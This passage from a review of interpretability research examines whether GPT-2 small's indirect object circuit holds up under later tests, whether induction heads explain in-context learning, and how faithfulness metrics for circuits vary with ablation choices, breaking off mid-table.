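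In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the name "Mary" activates a feature for a name that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature for "and", the word that came after the first "John". At the final "to", this leads to a feature for retrieving a name that follows "and", and the name movers attend to "Mary".

Retrieving the name after "and" gives the wrong answer in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". In this sentence, "Mary" activates a feature for a person or object that is likely to be central to the text. The repeated "John" suppresses the retrieval, and the name mover heads attend to the central name, "Mary", instead.

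Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and they examined only one sentence per order, too few to establish how general the difference is. Still, the difference fits well with Kissane and colleagues' result, because the word "and" distinguishes the two cases. If the difference holds more widely, the original circuit is an average over two somewhat different computations that use many of the same heads.

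Ge and colleagues also redescribe the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues described these heads as sending a signal to avoid the repeated name, while Ge and colleagues describe a signal to retrieve a particular kind of name. With two names in the sentence, avoiding one and retrieving the other have the same result, so tests on IOI sentences can't distinguish the two descriptions, though tests on sentences with three candidate names might.

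### The 2026 re-test

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the original study to demonstrate a new software framework. They patched each head's output at the last token while holding all other heads fixed. The three name movers again had the strongest negative effects of all 144 heads, and the two negative name movers had the strongest positive ones. The name movers also passed the copying test, with the name among the top five tokens in 96% to 100% of cases. These head groups are now a standard reference, and *ObserverBench* (2026) uses them as a known mechanism for testing other methods.

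Patching the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries had mixed effects. It lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the original and altered sentences for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6. Wang and colleagues had patched the queries of all three heads together, which could have hidden an exception.

An earlier experiment had hinted that head 9.6 was unusual. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues reported removing the name movers from their circuit one by one. The logit difference fell when they removed 9.9 and fell again, to 1.91, when they removed 10.0, but removing 9.6 as well raised it to 2.11. Perhaps 9.6 raises the logit difference by less than the negative heads lower it in response, so making 9.6 attend less to "Mary" would increase the difference slightly. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.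 Alternatively, 9.6 may find the right name without much help from the S-inhibition heads.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages. The logit difference rose from 3.484 to 3.520, so the model did marginally better at the task without the heads that supposedly produce the answer. The researchers conclude that the experiment doesn't show these heads to be necessary.

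### Whether self-repair accounts for the missing drop

The result is less surprising than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had found a drop of only 5% in 2022. Using different sentences or averages could easily explain the gap between −5% and +1%. The more important question is whether the name movers matter at all if the model does equally well without them.

Apart from the final rescaling, the logits are a sum of contributions. If the name movers contribute substantially in the intact model and the total stays the same without them, other contributions must have risen. The patching experiments show that the name movers do contribute, because patching them lowered the logit difference more than patching any other head did, with all other heads held fixed. An idle head would have had no effect in either experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because one experiment inserted outputs from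 altered sentences and the other inserted averages, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between the results.

By itself, this argument shows only that something compensated. If researchers could invoke self-repair whenever an ablation failed to do damage, no ablation could count against a circuit. Here, separate evidence shows which components change and by how much. Head 10.6 triples its contribution and the negative heads suppress less. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 10.7 began to favour the right answer. A slight improvement is also within the normal range, since Rushing and Nanda saw many cases on general text where the repair exceeded the original contribution.

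So self-repair very probably explains the result, and the name movers' role in the intact model stands. But the result does rule out the stronger claim that the model needs these three heads to do the task. Wang and colleagues didn't make that claim, and they included the backup heads in their circuit for this reason, but a reader who remembers only the three-step algorithm could easily assume it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output in such cases lies with the component that acts in the intact model or with the ones that would replace it. The answer depends on the purpose, because one needs the name movers to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence, but would have to deal with the backup heads too to stop it from doing so.

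Self-repair doesn't yet explain why the compensation is so nearly complete in this circuit. It was about 70% in McGrath and colleagues' model, and Rushing and Nanda found it to be partial on average and very uneven on general text. They suggest a possible reason, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the current state is a draft of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error is left, so a later head will do a job that an earlier one has left undone. This would fit the name movers well, but they also point to evidence against it, since previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have replacements.

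## The indirect object circuit on prompts it was not built for

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed discards the repeated name, so it works only when exactly one name repeats. If we take the usual sentence about Mary and John going to the store and insert "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, both names occur twice. The algorithm then discards both and has nothing to output, but GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

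### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues had already tried such sentences in 2022, using their knowledge of the circuit to fool the model. They inserted an extra sentence that mentioned either the indirect object or, as a control, the subject. The model made an error if it gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object.

| Extra sentence | Logit difference | Probability of the indirect object | Errors |
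|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Mentions the subject again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Mentions the indirect object again | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating "Mary" hurts the model's performance, and the control shows that the extra length isn't the cause. This is what one would expect if the model detects repeated names. But a model that treated all repeated names alike would not favor Mary over John, so it would be wrong about half the time. The actual error rate is well below that.

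Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads, which normally attend to the second "John", attended to the second "Mary" as well. They left investigating the mechanism to future work.

The effect is much smaller when the extra "Mary" is part of a place name. An informal experiment in 2026 compared sentences in which John and Mary went to "Mary Park" with sentences in which they went to a place such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate token heads responded to the repetition, giving the first "Mary" more than half of their attention, compared with almost none in the control sentences, but the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John".

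So detecting a repeated name isn't enough to suppress it. But the experimenter did no patching, so they couldn't say what directs the S-inhibition heads. The experimenter also wasn't sure they had read the original paper's predictions correctly, and asked for corrections.

### Why the circuit succeeds where the algorithm fails

Researchers have also tested the published circuit by itself on prompts that mention the indirect object twice (DoubleIO) or three times (TripleIO), and it works on these too. When they traced the circuit again on these prompts, they found all of the original components, with only some extra connections feeding into them.

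This looks like a success for the explanation, but part of it comes from how the circuit is defined. The circuit is a list of heads at particular positions, and the test replaces everything else with averages. On a prompt where both names repeat, this has the following effect:

1. The duplicate token and induction heads keep their real outputs only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the test replaces their outputs with averages over sentences in which no name repeats.
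2. The circuit therefore contains a repetition signal for John and none for Mary.
3. At the last word, the S-inhibition heads pick up the signal at the second "John" and turn the name movers away from him.
4. Nothing turns the name movers away from Mary, so they copy her name.

This shortcut is called S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second occurrence. The full model can't use it, because its duplicate token heads work at every position and flag both names. So the circuit and the model may produce the same answer in different ways.

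These results support the circuit as a list of components, since the same heads remain active on prompts that Wang and colleagues never used to find them, but they are evidence against the three-step algorithm. Wang and colleagues also describe the task as choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, and that rule gives the right answer when both names repeat. But it can't fully explain the model's behavior either, because a model that followed it would not have made errors on 23.4% of the sentences with an extra "Mary".

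### Different circuits for different sentences

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model uses a single circuit even across ordinary IOI sentences. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. Their method starts with the components that directly affect the correct answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it looks for the signals from earlier components that made the head attend where it did. It removes the most influential signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold, adds those signals to the circuit as connections, then repeats this for the heads that sent them.

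They used 3,000 prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. To compare two circuits, they took the share of parts that the two didn't have in common. They then grouped similar circuits and found that the groups depended on the model:

- In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups according to whether the subject or the indirect object came first.
- In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording, such as "working at" or "commuting to".
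- In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, neither factor separated them cleanly.

Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for IOI. But how different the circuits look depends on what counts as part of a circuit. The groups were less distinct when the researchers compared only the heads and MLPs, or only the connections between them, and most distinct when they also compared the signal each connection carried.

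Head 9.9, one of the name movers, appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups and does the same job in each, but it receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. When the indirect object comes first in the pair, the heads instead use more general signals about parallel structure.

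Franco and colleagues' result agrees well with Ge and colleagues' comparison of one sentence in each order. It is stronger evidence that the two name orders differ, because Franco and colleagues used thousands of prompts and a different method. Their descriptions of the signals are less certain, because a language model wrote them and, in GPT-2 small, only 63% of the signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text.

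Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore still summarizes which heads matter on average, but an account of what information those heads pass to one another needs at least two versions. The difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also counts against the idea that the task determines the mechanism. The two models are about the same size and learned the same task, but different features of the sentence change the circuit in each.

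### Why reported accuracies differ

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 audit of GPT-2 small by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, reports an accuracy of 79.7% and describes it as within the range that Wang and colleagues had reported. Wang and colleagues' figure was 99.3%, but the two figures measure different things.

Wang and colleagues only required "Mary" to score higher than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write the next few tokens and required the first word to be the right name. The second standard is much stricter, because the model gives the indirect object an average probability of only 49%. If the model continued "John gave a drink to" with "his", it could pass the first test but would fail the second.

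The blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* applied the two-name comparison to all of the roughly nine million sentences that fit the original templates with the subject first. The subject had the higher logit in 1.348% of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on 100,000 sentences covering both name orders and found 884 errors.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
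|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 | Indirect object scores above subject | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 | Indirect object scores above subject | 99.1% |
| *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* | About 9 million | Indirect object scores above subject | 98.7% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300 | First word written is the indirect object | 79.7% |

The choice of objects also lowered the accuracy in the audit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight, and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Without those 45 prompts, its accuracy would have been 92.5%. When they generated new sets of prompts from four other random seeds, overall accuracy rose as high as 85.7%, but the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. This may be because "the keys to" is often followed by "the" or "his" in ordinary text, so the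 model is less likely to predict a name.

A sparse autoencoder feature labelled as cryptographic keys was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought it caused the failures. But removing the feature didn't help. The model got two of the 45 prompts with "the keys" right, down from three. With the other seeds, different features ranked highest. The feature probably just responds to the word "keys".

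### Errors that the circuit doesn't reproduce

Even in the two-name comparison, the errors are systematic. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that the model often fails when the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie. The published algorithm can't explain this because it treats all names as interchangeable and ignores the direct object.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. It answered the rest correctly. The circuit still scored 95.6% on a standard measure of faithfulness based on the average logit difference, because the model's errors are too rare to affect the average much.

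The circuit reproduces far fewer of the model's errors than of its correct answers, and close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse, explain little of this gap. Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similar margin. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The type of ablation matters more. When the researchers used outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, though its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

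They then searched for missing inputs that would bring the errors back and added 63, each a head at a particular kind of position, such as the last word or the indirect object. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and lost agreement on 106 correct answers.

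Simply making the circuit bigger or more error-prone doesn't have the same effect. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors and at most 41.3%. Favouring the subject by a constant amount on every prompt reproduced 20.4%.

### How the object changes the answer

For "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the correct answer is "Sara", but the model gives a higher probability to "Courtney". According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because heads outside the published circuit pass on information about the object. This changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney" and therefore the signal they send to the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

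To test this, the researchers inserted the change in the S-inhibition signal into the queries of the published circuit's name movers, leaving the keys and values unchanged. The circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified can therefore produce most of these errors by themselves once they receive the altered signal.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues traced the alteration back to the object. They replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with the corresponding information for "snack", which restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the experiment but kept the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer mostly through the S-inhibition heads but also by other routes. It is still unknown which property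 of the object matters.

In some errors, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the indirect object's name, which alters the keys that the name movers use to find it. The positive name movers then retrieve the correct name less, while the negative ones retrieve it more, which lowers its logit. Inserting only these changed keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

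The 137 errors are the ones that the larger circuit had recovered, so the figure of 120 doesn't apply to the model's errors in general. Another 56 of the 225 remained unexplained. Still, the experiments support the roles of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers better than another test on correct answers would, because the same heads also account for many of the failures. The published explanation leaves out the inputs to those heads. Replacing the other heads with averages over many sentences removes most of the information specific to a particular object, so an influence like this is easy to miss.

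### The same heads on another task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. It found the same classes of heads performing the same steps, except that one role had changed. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, the single negative head in GPT-2 medium helps the model answer correctly, because it attends only to the repeated subject and lowers that name's score. It was the most important head for the logit difference.

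GPT-2 medium was then given a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Of the 32 most important heads for the Colored Objects task, 25 (78%) were also among the most important for IOI. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the step between these. IOI uses inhibition heads to signal which name the movers should avoid, while Colored Objects uses "content gatherer" heads to signal which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked information about the question from reaching the last position, accuracy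 fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The inhibition heads were active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues forced three of them, along with the negative head, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. When they changed only the inhibition heads, accuracy was 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts.

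This shows that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads isn't specific to names or to giving things away. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the task by itself, since the researchers specified which colours were wrong. The mechanism therefore depends partly on which parts the model already has. GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for two tasks that look unrelated, and it uses them rather badly on one of the tasks.

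The 78% overlap depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important. Merullo and colleagues used the top 2% of heads at each stage of the tracing, and acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

### A network with two heads

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny networks only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each sequence contains a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator, and the network must give the other name. With six possible names, there are only 60 such sequences. The networks have no MLPs and represent each token with eight numbers.

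A network with one layer and one head failed. It narrowed the answer down to the two names in the sequence and gave each a probability of about 50%. With two heads in the same layer, the network was right every time.

Adhikari's explanation is that one head adds the two names together and the other subtracts the wrong one from the right one. If the names are Mary and John and the answer is Mary, the sum is

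(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary.

Each name here stands for the direction that raises that name's logit. This slightly simplifies the real heads, because the second head also contributes something in the direction of the sum.

A two-layer network with one head per layer performed similarly but worked differently, because its second head used the first head's output. Removing that output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. In the 2025 preprint, Adhikari concluded that the two layers interact mainly through queries and values. The published version (Adhikari, 2026) instead names queries and keys, so the details of this circuit are less settled than those of the first.

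The same 60 sequences led to different mechanisms in two small networks, and neither closely resembles the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. The mechanism depends on the network's design as well as the task.

Adhikari also argues that circuits in models like GPT-2 may be more complicated than a task requires because the models must learn many tasks at once. This is plausible, since Merullo and colleagues found that heads serve more than one task. But the symbolic task is also far easier than the original, because the names are always in the same places, there are no other words, and the network sees every possible sequence during training. A better test would be to train a network only on full English IOI sentences and see whether its circuit is still simpler than GPT-2's.

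## Induction heads: the mechanism and its disputed role

Wang and colleagues could label four heads in the indirect object circuit as induction heads because researchers had already found such heads in other models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made two claims about these heads, which have held up to different degrees. The mechanism claim is that transformers contain heads that continue repeated patterns in a particular way. The majority claim is that these heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights.

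### Two heads that continue a pattern

If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction circuit raises the logit for B. On the sequence A B C A, it works as follows:

1. At B, a previous token head attends to A and adds a record that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds B.
3. The induction head copies B to the output, which raises B's logit.

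If the next token is B, the same steps lead to C, as in Barez and colleagues' example. The circuit can therefore repeat a whole passage.

The two heads have to be in different layers, because the key at B's position contains no information about A until an earlier head copies it there. A standard one-layer transformer therefore can't form induction heads.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised word pairs. It also causes characteristic mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that as induction heads formed during training, a model got better at completing the repeated "Dursleys" and worse at predicting that first "Mrs Potter".

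In small models without MLPs, researchers could read this mechanism from the weights. They couldn't do so in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

A head can meet this definition in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that A. In a large model, the label "induction head" therefore describes a head's behavior on repeated text without establishing its mechanism.

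### The case for the majority claim

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text. With the sign arranged so that higher is better, their score is

loss at token 50 − loss at token 500,

averaged over many texts. They studied 34 transformers during training, ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, and gave six arguments:

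- **Timing.** In models with at least two layers, induction heads form abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The score rises in the same period from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stays there. A score of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.
- **Architecture.** The researchers let each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key, so that a single layer could perform induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.
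- **Ablation.** Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the score. In small models without MLPs, these heads accounted for almost all of it.
- **Wider behaviour.** In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that met the definition also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns. One gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category.
- **Mechanism.** Finding earlier matches and copying what followed should improve later predictions, and the same circuit could match similar items instead of identical ones.
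- **Continuity.** Small and large models follow similar curves during training, which suggests a common cause.

They also rated their evidence:

| Induction heads account for | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

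"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its full-scale models. It also notes that the abrupt change might mark the moment when a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would enable induction and other mechanisms at the same time. A constant in-context learning score after that moment doesn't imply a constant mechanism. The paper rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "Medium", which seems generous because the main support is timing and analogy with small models.

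### Function vector heads

"In-context learning" also commonly means few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model performs it on a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Plain copying can't produce this answer because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

Function vector heads offer another explanation. They carry a compressed description of the task, here something like "name the capital", which later parts of the model apply to the new case. To find such heads, a researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task. The researcher then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the saved average. The head's score is

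probability of the right answer with the average inserted − probability without it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

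Removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects in the smallest model. In larger models, removing function vector heads did much more damage, and the gap grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt plot these effects against the number of heads removed, so no single value summarises them.

Induction heads and function vector heads are difficult to separate because a head can be both. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function vector score, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and the top heads of one kind typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes function vector heads.

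To separate the effects of induction heads from those of function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function vector heads still hurt it substantially.

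The result changed with the loss-based score. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that score more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one name for two measurements. They had described both meanings and chosen the loss-based one because it was more general, while acknowledging that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

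That score can also be misleading. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They suggest that when ordinary prediction gets worse, context has more room to improve it.

### Tasks that copying can solve

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Yin and Steinhardt's. Both papers measured few-shot accuracy, so the loss-based score can't explain this disagreement.

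In one of their tasks, the model sees four-letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeat a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. It then has to label a new sequence. These are the accuracies with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Their induction attention blocked | Random 1% of heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
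| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |

The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. A hate speech task was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads. This overlap may partly explain the results, since Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function vector scores. Blocking the attention pattern while leaving the heads in place only partly answers the objection. In the letter tasks, the block covered labels, line breaks and colons, so a head that gathered a task description from the labels would lose its input too.

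Few-shot accuracy probably also depends on induction heads more for some tasks than for others, possibly because only some tasks have answers that can be copied from the prompt. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label can give the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection that also includes tasks like naming capitals, where the answer usually doesn't appear in the prompt.

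### Training with copying suppressed

Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed them to learn. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) tested this with a training method called Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of tokens repeated one from earlier in the context, they excluded the prediction of its second token from the training loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed much of the reward for copying.

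They compared a Hapax model with an ordinary one of the same size, a billion parameters:

| Measurement | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, early in training | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that call for new answers | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

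Excluding the same number of tokens at random left repetition at 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from didn't cause the loss of copying. The last two rows suggest that some of the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy came from copying answers that happened to appear in the examples. When copying wasn't possible, the Hapax model did better.

The loss-based score, by contrast, jumped early in the ordinary model's training, as Olsson and colleagues had described, but seemed to get worse as the Hapax model trained. When Şahin and colleagues counted only positions where copying couldn't supply the right token, the two models didn't differ significantly. So the usual score mostly measures copying. Nearly a third of the tokens continue a repeated pair, so it is unsurprising that learning to copy visibly affects the loss.

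The Hapax result is the best evidence against the claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning, but accuracy was low in both models. The main comparison used only one training run of each, though two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter comparison showed similar trends. Hapax also weakened induction heads without eliminating them.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened on the training data instead. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they identified the samples that most encouraged induction heads to form, many of which were repetitive code or markup. Removing these samples delayed the heads, repeating them made the heads form earlier, and in-context learning changed in the same direction. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for the link between induction heads and in-context learning. But the same samples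 may also teach other ways of using context, and the study tested only small models, in which Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered.

How much a model relies on these heads also depends on its design. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a separate copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet copied better. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) trained models that duplicated layers during training or reused the same layers several times. Removing induction heads hurt these models more than a standard one, as measured by few-shot tasks and loss on later tokens, even though all had seen the same data.

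### Looser forms of induction

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models match similar items as well as identical ones, completing A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. Failures to find a role for literal copying therefore don't refute the whole proposal.

Later work supports the looser idea but often attributes it to other heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found "concept" induction heads that copy whole words or meanings, alongside those that copy tokens. The concept heads handle word-level translation. When the researchers removed the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar circuit for sums whose answers are all one too high, in which the heads pass on the operation "add one" instead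 of a token. Induction of this kind is close to a function vector, so the distinction between the rival explanations may be partly a matter of definition.

Even loose copying doesn't explain everything a model can learn from a prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up word endings for "big", "one" and "many", showed them the form for "big one", and asked for "big many". Copying the nearest example gives the wrong ending. Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer and eight strongly favoured the correct one. In a separate training experiment, suppressing the attention behind copying never led a small model to produce the correct form.

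### What became of the two claims

The claim about how induction heads work has held up. Researchers keep finding heads with the defining behaviour in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, although the full account of the mechanism comes from small models.

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning holds in a narrower form. Induction heads drive much of the fall in loss over the course of a text, largely because text is repetitive, and they help with few-shot tasks whose answers a model can copy from its examples. For few-shot learning in general, function vector heads matter more in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

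Induction heads may still help a model learn to do few-shot tasks. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function vector heads turn into induction heads. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function vector heads became strong. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads serve as a stepping stone to function vector heads. Şahin and colleagues found that function vector heads developed under Hapax too, which makes it unlikely that a model needs the usual burst of induction heads to form them. However, the few induction heads that remained could have been enough.

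## Whether the usual tests can tell rival circuits apart

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit on the same task with slightly different procedures and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. A score that depends this much on the procedure may not help much in choosing between two circuits.

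### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues started from the original test, which replaced heads outside the circuit with averages over three-name sentences, and varied these choices:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score.
- Using outputs from individual three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the score, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
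- Ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies, and ablating at every position, lowered it.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.

When they ablated connections and kept the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. They find this concerning because that version most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

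The score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit scores 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The percentages for individual sentences also vary widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, and they are higher when the subject comes first.

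Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the signal to zero makes the model's output wrong.

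The same applies to the indirect object task. Replacing activations with averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the name. These averages also make the S2 hacking described earlier possible. If zeros were used instead, the circuit would also have to determine that a name should come next. Two researchers using different replacements could therefore find different circuits for the same sentences and both be right.

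### A direction that only seems to matter

Researchers also patch parts of a component's activity. A component's output is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, and a direction in that space may correspond to a piece of information. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction by trying to make patching along it change the network's output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along such a direction can change the network's output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

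A case with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, is enough to see how. Let h₁ be 1 if Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 if John's does, but suppose no later component reads it. Later components do read h₂, but it is 0 for every sentence. The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant. Now a researcher runs a sentence with Mary first, at the point (1, 0), and copies in values from a sentence with John first, at (−1, 0):

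| What the researcher copies | Patched point | Change in h₂ |
|---|---|---|
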